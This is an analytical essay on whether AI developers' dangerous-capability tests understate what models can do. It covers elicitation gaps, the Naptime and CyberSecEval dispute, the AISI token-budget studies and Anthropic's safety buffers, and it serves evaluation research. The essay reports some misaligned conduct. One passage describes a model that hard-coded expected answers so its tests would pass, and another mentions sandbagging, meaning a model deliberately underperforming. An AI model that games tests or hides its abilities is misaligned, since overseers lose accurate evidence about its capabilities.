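# How AI developers answer the charge that their capability tests are too weak

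## How capability tests lead to a release decision

AI developers usually test a powerful model before releasing it to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems or do damage on a similar scale. Most large developers have also published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

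Critics say capability tests are too weak because testers often fail to draw out what a model can do, so a verdict of "not dangerous" lacks support. Developers and their defenders give four main replies: their thresholds are low enough to leave a margin, they have stronger evidence that they cannot publish, better testing would take too much time and money, and they apply precautionary safeguards anyway, which makes the exact verdict less important. The strength of each reply depends on how a test result leads to a release decision and where in that process a weak test does harm.

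### From a harmful task to a verdict

The process starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how. One threat in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a novice with a basic technical background who creates a known biological weapon with a model's help. Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI uses proxy tests. Domain experts write questions on five stages of the work, from the first idea to release of the biological agent, and these include questions on troubleshooting laboratory processes. Other tests check whether the model can operate relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online.

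OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance for each automated test. A score at this level is a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The group also considers how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine its conclusion. If it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it checks whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on release.

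A chain like this can fail at several steps. The threat model may miss a route to harm, or the stand-in may differ too much from the real task. The charge of weak testing is mostly about whether the model's score reflects what it can do.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra went through every step of this process in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest capability level for cybersecurity. That was enough for OpenAI to tighten network and tool access and pause internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. By September 1 it had more evidence, described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have met those flaws in its training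 data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI changed its verdict from "cannot rule out" to "meets". It released the model two days later, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) (a system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model). At first, only a small group of testers was to get Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

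### The three main frameworks

OpenAI's safety framework has two capability levels. A model rated High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

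Anthropic numbers its sets of safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and ASL-4 was the name for the next, stricter set. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps these labels only for safeguards already in place. For more capable future models, it describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

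Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each critical capability level as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. The company added lower "tracked" levels in April 2026. It also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level.

### What a failed test proves

Astra showed that it could break out of a hardened browser by doing it. If it had failed, the testers could not have been sure that it lacked the skill, because they might have given it poor tools or stopped too early.

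Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model that passes a test can do at least tasks like that one, provided it did not simply remember the answer. But testers have no principled way of telling whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, so a model that fails today could succeed next month with more training, better software around it or a new way of prompting.

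They allow an exception for misuse by people, and most of the argument about testing concerns it. In these cases, only the abilities that people can draw out of a model matter. If the testers are better at this than any later attacker, their failure to draw out an ability is good evidence that attackers will fail too. How good the testers must be therefore depends on who the attackers are. Testers can easily beat an ordinary user with a chat window, but a patient user with months to spend and a method for getting round refusals is harder to beat. A thief who has copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can retrain it at leisure and so can do nearly as much with it as the developer can. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state. The exception does not cover a model that acts on its own against its developer's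 wishes, since such a model might use abilities that no human tester found.

Developers accept much of this criticism. OpenAI writes that it regards any one-time elicitation of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind says its tests need to be conservative because other actors may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk. It makes an exception for the ability to automate AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does. The remaining dispute is whether developers compensate for the weak evidence that a model's failure on a test provides.

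Developers can learn more from a model's failure by using a rule-out test, which is easier than the dangerous task itself. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a version called a "bottleneck assessment". Suppose experts believe that novices who want a biological weapon get stuck on laboratory skills. Testers then check whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory protocol. If it cannot, the bottleneck remains, and novices cannot complete the much longer task of making a weapon by that route.

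The inference is sound if the step is necessary and the model failed because it lacked the ability. Threat modelling can support the first condition, but the only support for the second is how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. Passing the test does not show that a model is dangerous, and the Forum describes developers responding to a pass by running a fuller simulation of the threat or adding precautionary safeguards.

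The Forum also describes an approach that takes fewer resources, in which a developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model is less capable in every area, the developer judges it safe too. But if testers underrated the older model's capabilities, that error carries over to the new judgment.

### What elicitation consists of

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, gives examples that run from carefully written prompts to access to external tools. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, seven address it. The usual techniques each repair a different kind of false failure:

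- A version of the model that does not refuse. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and on a score sheet a refusal can look just like an inability. OpenAI therefore tests with a version that almost never refuses, which may mean making a separate variant.
- Tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run code, keep notes and work in steps. It repairs the failures of a model that knows what to do and has no means of doing it.
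- Prompting. Clear instructions and worked examples repair misunderstandings of the task. Prompts can also keep a model from stopping early: in the experiments in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the software automatically told the model to carry on whenever it produced a message without using a tool.
- Longer runs. Some failures are only cut-offs, where the model was still making progress when its allowance of time or text ran out.
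- Repeated attempts. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a single failure may be bad luck.
- Further training, or fine-tuning, on examples of the task. This repairs failures where the ability is present but unpractised, or where the model is holding it back (researchers call this sandbagging). *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted remedy for sandbagging, and a strong one that needs only a small number of correct demonstrations.

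Unlike the other techniques, fine-tuning requires somebody to supply correct demonstrations, and as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody has these for a kind of attack that humans have not yet invented. Fine-tuning also depends more than the other techniques on which attacker the developer has in mind. OpenAI gives it as an example of a step for models whose weights it plans to release. Leaving it out is reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers, since users who cannot retrain the model cannot use the capabilities that retraining would reveal. But someone who steals the weights can retrain the model, so a verdict reached without fine-tuning depends partly on the company's security.

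The effect of repeated attempts can be worked out exactly. Let *p* be the chance that the model solves a task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that it succeeds at least once, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Both figures can describe the same model on the same task, so a reader who sees only one may get the wrong impression of what the model can do.

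Rare successes are the bigger problem for a release decision, because a short test can easily miss them. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a tester who runs the task ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. A user who runs it 500 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula applies to a single task with a fixed *p*, so an average over many tasks can mislead. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also scores 10%, but extra attempts will not help it. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. This is usually easy with a software attack, which either opens the target machine or does not, and the attacker loses little from 499 failures. An error in a laboratory protocol may go unnoticed until weeks of work and scarce materials have been used up. Pass@k therefore reflects the real danger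 better in cybersecurity than in biology.

### Who is replying, and what to ask of the reply

Most replies to the charge of weak testing do not answer a named critic. A few can fairly be called direct answers, because in them a company or a member of its staff responds publicly to a particular criticism.

More often, developers reply indirectly, through reasons they give for another purpose in a policy or system card. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It explained the change in its changelog, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. That reason is directly relevant to the complaint that tests are shallow.

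Third parties also make arguments on the developers' behalf. The Frontier Model Forum lists resource constraints among the factors in a developer's choice of tests, and presents its account as a description of the whole field, not any one company's methods.

The kind of reply affects what readers can conclude about a developer. A company that answers a critic directly has taken a position on the critic's evidence. A company that gives a reason in a policy has committed itself to a practice, but not to the claim that the practice meets the objection. A third party's argument may well be the best reply, but it isn't evidence of what a given developer did or believed.

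Whatever its origin, a reply should face three questions:

1. Does it deny that the measurement was weak, or does it argue that the weakness does no harm? To claim unpublished evidence is to deny the weakness. An appeal to a margin or to precautionary safeguards can grant it, and then everything depends on whether the margin is wide enough or the safeguards work. An appeal to cost, taken alone, does neither. It explains why the test was weak and leaves the verdict as unsupported as before.

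2. Can an outsider check it? *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one framework in which the developer promised to match its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. The grade for that promise was 75%. Missing were the resources that the developer assumed attackers to have, and specifics such as the computing power it spent on fine-tuning. Without such figures nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept the promise.

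3. Does it survive a large elicitation gap, meaning a large difference between what the test showed and what the same model can do when better elicited? Barnett and Thiergart cite a model that went from exploiting 5% of a set of software flaws to 71% in a single attempt once researchers gave it better scaffolding. A reply may hold up well against an error of a few percentage points and fail against one of that size.

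## The critics' case that tests understate what models can do

The jump from 5% to 71% comes from a 2024 dispute over Meta's cybersecurity tests. Critics have since pointed to similar discrepancies in tests by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much scores rise when a model gets more time and attempts. Many of these gaps are large, but it is harder to show that any would have changed a developer's verdict.

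### Meta's cyber tests and Project Naptime

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, by Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), includes tests in which a language model is given the source code of a small program with a memory error and asked for an input that would exploit it. One set covers buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and an attacker uses the excess to overwrite adjacent memory. No model did well, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defence. Meta then ran the same challenges on its own model, Llama 3, which did no better than security researchers' traditional tools, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

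In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand, of Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that Meta had made the task unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole source file and had to reply at once with a single string. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss, as human researchers do when looking for flaws. They built a system called Naptime that gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. The model could reason at length, take up to 16 steps in each attempt and submit its answer to an automatic check. Glazunov and Brand then ran OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests in both formats. Meta had published a score of 0.05 for this model, where 1.00 means solving every challenge.

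| Setup | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's format, re-run by Glazunov and Brand | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra attempts alone raised the score from 0.02 to 0.20, but only through partial solutions. With Naptime's tools, reasoning and feedback, the model scored 0.71 in a single attempt. Naptime changed all three at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

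Smaller models gained much less at first. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 in twenty attempts with Naptime. When Glazunov and Brand read the transcripts, they found that the smaller models seemed to be failing because the prompt did not mention that the task was to exploit a memory error. They added one sentence saying so, and Flash's score rose to 0.72.

Some of the improvement did not reflect hidden ability. On tests with more complex memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 to 0.76. Part of the rise came from a memory-checking tool that made crashes easier to detect, which doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32 even without Naptime. Another part came from a mistake in the tests that let models crash some programs trivially. After Glazunov and Brand fixed the mistake, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55.

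Meta responded a month later in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, by Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024). They cited Naptime, acknowledged that their own exploitation tests used a single prompt without tools, and left tools and scaffolding to future work. On those tests the largest version of Llama 3 beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%, which they described as incremental progress. The result could also have been a warning, because GPT-4 Turbo had just reached a perfect score on some of these challenges with better tools, and a model that beat it without tools might have matched it with them. Nobody tested Llama 3 with those tools, and Glazunov and Brand published results only for OpenAI's and Google's models. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% therefore shows that Meta's test was weak, but leaves Llama 3's capabilities unknown.

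Wan and colleagues also ran Llama 3 through a simulated ransomware attack 85 times. It found open ports and network services, but all its attempts to exploit a flaw failed. Like the earlier tests, this one was weak because the testers had not tried standard prompting strategies, such as asking the model to plan before acting. They wrote that attackers who put more work into prompts, fine-tuning or agent software might succeed more often. Any attacker was free to do that work, because Meta had published Llama 3's weights. The testers still judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low because the model had shown so little ability.

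Meta's study of uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, is better evidence because it did not depend on setting up an autonomous agent well. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a hacking challenge without Llama 3 and then an hour on a similar one with it. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, but results varied so much between participants that the study could have detected only a large effect, so novices may still have benefited.

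Meta therefore granted that its measurement was weak but kept its verdict, without estimating how much better the model would have done with tools. Meta (2025) described its next suite, CyberSecEval 4, as a set of tests for defensive uses such as repairing flaws. Irregular, an outside firm, later tested a newer Meta model for offensive ability. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results that agreed with Meta's verdict that the model could not carry out the attacks described in Meta's safety framework by itself.

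### Discrepancies at the leading developers

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (June 2025) extended the charge to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety. His main complaint is that the companies rarely explain why their results imply that a model is safe. He adds that they do a poor job of drawing out their models' abilities, so the published scores understate them.

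His clearest example uses RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches an expert's. On a subset of four tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the model known as Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset, so the gap between the two testers' scores for that model was about ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

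*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that METR found that, on some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation had a much larger effect than differences between model versions. That makes it riskier to judge a new model safe by comparing it with an older one.

Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability depended heavily on how many attempts were counted. The company first reported about 0.15 for a single attempt, Stein-Perlman writes, and later recalculated the score for several attempts and got about 0.72. Repeated attempts alone could produce an increase of that size. If 0.15 were the chance of solving a task in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts would be about 0.73. The higher number is usually more relevant to AI research, because researchers can run a model repeatedly, time each version of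 the code and keep the fastest.

Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often. By 2025 it was giving models one attempt at AI research tasks, as OpenAI did. Stein-Perlman still agreed with Anthropic's original reasoning. Anthropic did not make this change to all its tests. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gave cybersecurity results for between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge.

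Developers also tested some models without obvious tools. OpenAI's Deep Research, a version of its model built to search the web, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges without internet access. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of biology questions without search or bioinformatics software. This omission mattered less because Anthropic already considered the scores too high for the test to rule anything out.

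Stein-Perlman also included the Meta case. He did not think the model was dangerous, but he objected that Meta's tests could not have ruled the danger out. In his view, Meta had reached the correct verdict by bad reasoning, which would have given the same verdict for a dangerous model.

### An estimate for the biological threshold

In mid-2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it plausible that, contrary to the developers' conclusions, OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had all passed the capability thresholds for biological weapons in their developers' safety frameworks. He put the chance at perhaps 35% for o3, if its abilities were drawn out well.

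His two main reasons were that these models did better than expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test and that he knew of no public test that ruled out the danger. He considered the virology test, a set of questions on practical laboratory problems, perhaps the best available measure of the relevant skill. OpenAI took a similar position, saying that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

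Greenblatt cautioned that he was not saying the models were likely to be above the thresholds, that he was not an expert in some of the relevant fields, and that much of his understanding was second-hand. His 35% estimate is one informed person's judgment, and nobody can derive it from the test scores.

Greenblatt's figure also does not isolate the effect of elicitation, because it is for a well-elicited o3 and he gave none for o3 as OpenAI had tested it. Much of his doubt concerned what a high score on virology questions means for a novice in a laboratory, which better elicitation cannot settle. Still, if he was about right, OpenAI's verdict had roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong, which is high for a decision about biological weapons.

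### Controlled measurements of the gap

The cases so far either compare tests that differed in several ways or rely on judgment. In controlled measurements, testers keep the model fixed and change how they use it.

An early attempt to put such gains on one scale was *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). They looked at techniques that people apply after a model's main training, such as tools, prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and asked how much extra training would have brought the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without it would need computation *C′* to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

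gain = *C′* / *C*

A small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. On those benchmarks, tool use therefore improved the small model more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers, often the ones that introduced a technique, rather than running their own experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains also applied to only one kind of task. The survey is good evidence that cheap improvements were common in the models of that time, but its estimates do not apply to current models, because developers have already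 built many of these techniques into them.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a more recent figure, from a 2025 forecast of AI agents' capabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in a benchmark of real software repairs with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, a gap of about 30 percentage points for one model on one benchmark.

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest controlled experiment, which varied the number of tokens a model could use on a task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token budget limits how long it can work. Six models used the same scaffold on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. They could submit answers repeatedly, and when the full record of their work grew too long, a summary of the earlier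 work replaced it. The table shows the models' average gain in percentage points when their budget rose from the top of the range in published tests to the experiment's limit.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
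| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More tokens made little difference where testers already allowed generous budgets. But AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gain from a larger budget therefore depends on where the original test stopped. On HealthBench, however, every model stopped improving within an already small budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

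Because the scaffold stayed the same, this design can show that the larger budget caused the gains. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve, because they used one simple scaffold and did not retrain the models. But their scoring was lenient. They counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later changed its answer, and solve rates fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or the last submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it did not. As with repeated attempts, the larger figure is a better guide to cyberattacks than to laboratory work.

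In cybersecurity, there is stronger evidence that small token budgets lead tests to understate ability. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular ran models on their own private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI writes that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

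Extra budget has an even larger effect on estimates of the longest task a model can manage. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures tasks by how long a skilled human would need and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the hardest ones first. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

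Attackers need no particular technical expertise to get these gains. In tests on two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This weakens the defence that testers are better than most attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, because a tester who writes better prompts may still see less than an attacker who lets the model run for longer.

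The gap also appears to be growing. AISI found that newer models make better use of large token budgets than older ones do, and that progress over the past year looks about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A budget that was large enough to test last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

This evidence has limits. The cybersecurity samples were large enough to show the trend but too small for precise success rates, and AISI notes that some of METR's results on software tasks do not show the same steady improvement. FrontierMath contributed only twelve tasks to the experiment. More importantly, AISI compared large budgets with those common in published tests, not with the budgets that particular developers used to reach their conclusions. It has shown that a developer with a small budget could badly underrate a model, but whether a given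 developer did so depends on how it ran its tests.

### Doubts about the charge

Stein-Perlman called his examples of bad elicitation "cherry-picked" and said a systematic analysis was impossible with public information. His cases show that large gaps occur at leading companies, but not how often. The AISI experiment is less open to the charge of cherry-picking because it applied one method to every benchmark. It found large gains on some benchmarks and almost none on others, so neither critics nor developers can assume a standard size for the gap.

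The two RE-Bench scores, 0.21 and 0.51, are also hard to compare. Anthropic wrote that it had modified the tasks and that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that the real reason was worse elicitation, but allowed that Anthropic might have had a good excuse. Some of the difference could come from the infrastructure or the modified tasks, but Anthropic did not explain how much, and nobody outside the company can tell.

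Even if METR's score was the right one, Anthropic's verdict might have been the same. A score of 0.51 is only about halfway from the starting solution to an expert's, and Anthropic did not rely on RE-Bench alone. On a set of hard software problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 23% against a threshold of 50%, which leaves room for a fairly large error. The result was much closer on a test of removing duplicate data, where the model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials and needed 6 to reach the threshold. A slightly better prompt could have changed that result, although Anthropic based its overall verdict on a wide range of tasks.

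A more basic doubt, which Glazunov and Brand raised about their own results, is that benchmarks can overstate what a model can do in practice. A hacking challenge always contains a flaw, and the model knows where to enter its answer. Real security research is largely a matter of working out where to look in a large system. They thought models still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Irregular's test of Muse Spark is consistent with this. The model solved four of six hard or expert-level single-step challenges at least once, but could not complete attacks from start to finish.

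In one of Anthropic's test runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to speed up a piece of training code. Its solution ran seven times as fast as the original, compared with four times for the human reference solution. The model then broke its own solution and wrote the expected answers into the code so that the tests would pass. The final version was slower than the earlier one. A tester would have underrated the model by measuring only the final speed, or overrated it by checking only whether the tests passed.

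A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post used this doubt to defend the companies. The commenter argued that current tests do not require long-term memory or learning on the job, so high scores mean little, high thresholds are reasonable and weak elicitation matters less. This argument works only if the two errors cancel out. If a test overstates practical ability and weak elicitation understates it, both by unknown amounts, the developer does not know which error is larger. The overstatement has also been shrinking in cybersecurity. In 2024 it was fair to say that success on isolated challenges was far from real security research, but GPT-6 Astra's attack on a hardened browser in 2026 was real security research.

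These doubts weaken the claim that developers have released dangerous models by mistake more than the claim that the tests could not support the verdicts. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) turns the second claim into a proposal that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. If a developer cannot do this, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond its results on those specific tests. Critics would then not have to prove that a model was dangerous, which outsiders can rarely do.

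For token budgets, a developer can provide part of that justification simply by running the same test at several budgets and publishing the resulting curve, as AISI recommends. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the developer has measured only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, a larger budget with the same setup would probably add little, although better tools or further training might still raise the score. On the buffer overflow tests in Meta's original format, GPT-4 Turbo would probably have levelled off at around half the maximum score regardless of the number of attempts, but with Naptime it reached a perfect score in ten attempts.

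## The reply that thresholds leave a safety margin

A developer can admit that its tests understate a model's capabilities and still defend its conclusion about the model, provided that it acts on a test result well below the dangerous level. The understatement only has to be smaller than the gap between that result and the dangerous level. Anthropic gave the most precise version of this reply in 2023, with figures that anyone can check.

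### Anthropic's 2023 design

Anthropic (2023) set out the safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it was worried about what it called overshooting, where a developer finds that a model has already passed the dangerous level. This can happen when a developer tests only occasionally, since models become more capable during training and thorough tests take a long time.

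Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective compute rose fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having twice the computation. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning the tests should trigger when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

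Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The test should then trigger at 100. A model with 99 units would not trigger it, and Anthropic could train the model up to 396 units before the next test was due, which is still below 600. Because the sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, training could continue while the testers worked.

If a model triggered a test before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If it found that the test had been too cautious and the model was far from dangerous, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. This was a sensible rule for a company still learning where to place its tests, but it meant that a triggered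 test could lead to a harder test instead of stronger safeguards.

Anthropic tried to make its trigger for autonomy cautious. The danger was a model that could copy itself, gather resources and survive on the internet. As placeholders, Anthropic listed five simpler tasks, such as adding a hidden behaviour to an open language model, each of which should take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task with one success in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the trigger. Each try could use about $1,000 of computation, roughly the cost of an expert for eight hours. Anthropic also planned to have someone read the transcripts and look for failures caused by a poor setup.

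These terms favored the model, but five tasks is a small sample. The model had to pass three to reach half. A model that could pass 60% of all such tasks would still have about a one-in-three chance of passing two or fewer of five chosen at random.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) defined "red-line" capabilities as those that would present too much risk under the safeguards the company had at the time. Anthropic promised either to show that its models lacked these capabilities or to act as if they had them.

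The employee who posted the piece on LessWrong, and who signed a note in it as Zac, explained "yellow lines" in the comments. A yellow-line test is a rule-out test that is easier to build or run than a red-line test. Anthropic designs it so that any model that fails it would also fail the red-line test. Zac gave the example of a task on autonomous replication that left out one step, registering a misspelt version of Anthropic's web address, because the number of good misspellings is limited. If a model passed a yellow-line test, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had stronger safeguards or had run new tests showing that the model was below the red line.

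Like any rule-out test, a yellow line proves little if the model fails only because of poor tools. The margin also depends on how the test is made easier, since leaving out the web address does not help a model that gets stuck on the programming. A yellow line could therefore be far below the red line or just below it, and Zac gave no figure for the distance.

### The exchange over Claude 3 Opus

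At about the same time, Anthropic published a report on its tests of Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model. The report included an unusual estimate of what the testers might have missed. Staff thought that after three more months of work on elicitation, with no further pretraining (the main stage of training), the model would have roughly a 30% chance of passing the yellow line for autonomy, a 30% chance of passing at least one for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of passing one for cyberattacks.

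Anthropic did not combine these figures. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of passing at least one yellow line would be about 53% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95). It could be from 30% to 65%, depending on how much the outcomes overlapped.

On LessWrong, a reader asked how high such an estimate would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as already crossed. The question was about the general policy, and the reader was not worried about Claude 3 itself. Anthropic had committed to testing with close to its best elicitation techniques, so the reader thought it reasonable to give some weight to forecasts of better elicitation.

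Zac replied that yellow lines were already a buffer, because they were sufficient to rule out red lines, and that red lines added a buffer of 6x effective compute before any real danger. He therefore thought it reasonable to continue almost regardless of how likely the next round of tests was to trigger a yellow line. He said that pausing early would disrupt other projects, and that Anthropic could instead use the time to prepare safeguards or better tests. He expected the company to repeat the tests ahead of schedule if it developed a new technique that seemed likely to trigger a yellow line.

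He also warned against tying a pause to the estimates, which were meant to show where more research was needed. He thought this would distort people's judgment. This is a good argument, because staff who know that a high estimate will stop their colleagues' work have a reason to give a lower one. Also, treating a likely crossing of the yellow line as an actual crossing has the same effect as lowering the line, which Anthropic could have done openly.

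But Anthropic's own documents do not clearly show a buffer on a buffer. The 2023 policy had a single 6x buffer, between the level that triggered a test and the level of concern. Another commenter in the same thread guessed that this buffer lay between the yellow line and the red line, while Zac put it between the red line and real danger. Anthropic's post, however, defined a red-line capability as one that already presented too much risk under existing safeguards. By that definition, there is no margin above the red line, and the only margin is the unmeasured gap between yellow and red. Unless Anthropic had set a separate margin at each stage, Zac counted the same buffer twice.

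The estimates also concerned Claude 3 Opus with no further pretraining, not a future, larger model. Much of what better elicitation revealed would therefore have been in the model all along, and someone who stole the weights could have looked for it without waiting for Anthropic's next test. However, three months of work could include training that gives the model new skills, and Anthropic wrote in its post that there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit an ability and training a model to have it.

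It is unclear what the 30% referred to. The report described it as the chance of passing the "current" yellow line. Zac said he had been thinking of the tests Anthropic would develop for the next round, whose difficulty he did not know, and that colleagues might have been thinking of the current ones. If so, the figure averages answers to two different questions, and although it could still guide research, it would be a poor basis for a verdict.

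### How large an error the buffer covers

One can calculate from the 2023 figures how much weak elicitation the design could tolerate. Let *D* be the effective compute at which a well-elicited model becomes dangerous, and let *G* be the factor by which weak elicitation understates a model's effective compute. If *G* is 3, a poorly elicited model performs in tests like a well-elicited model with a third of its effective compute.

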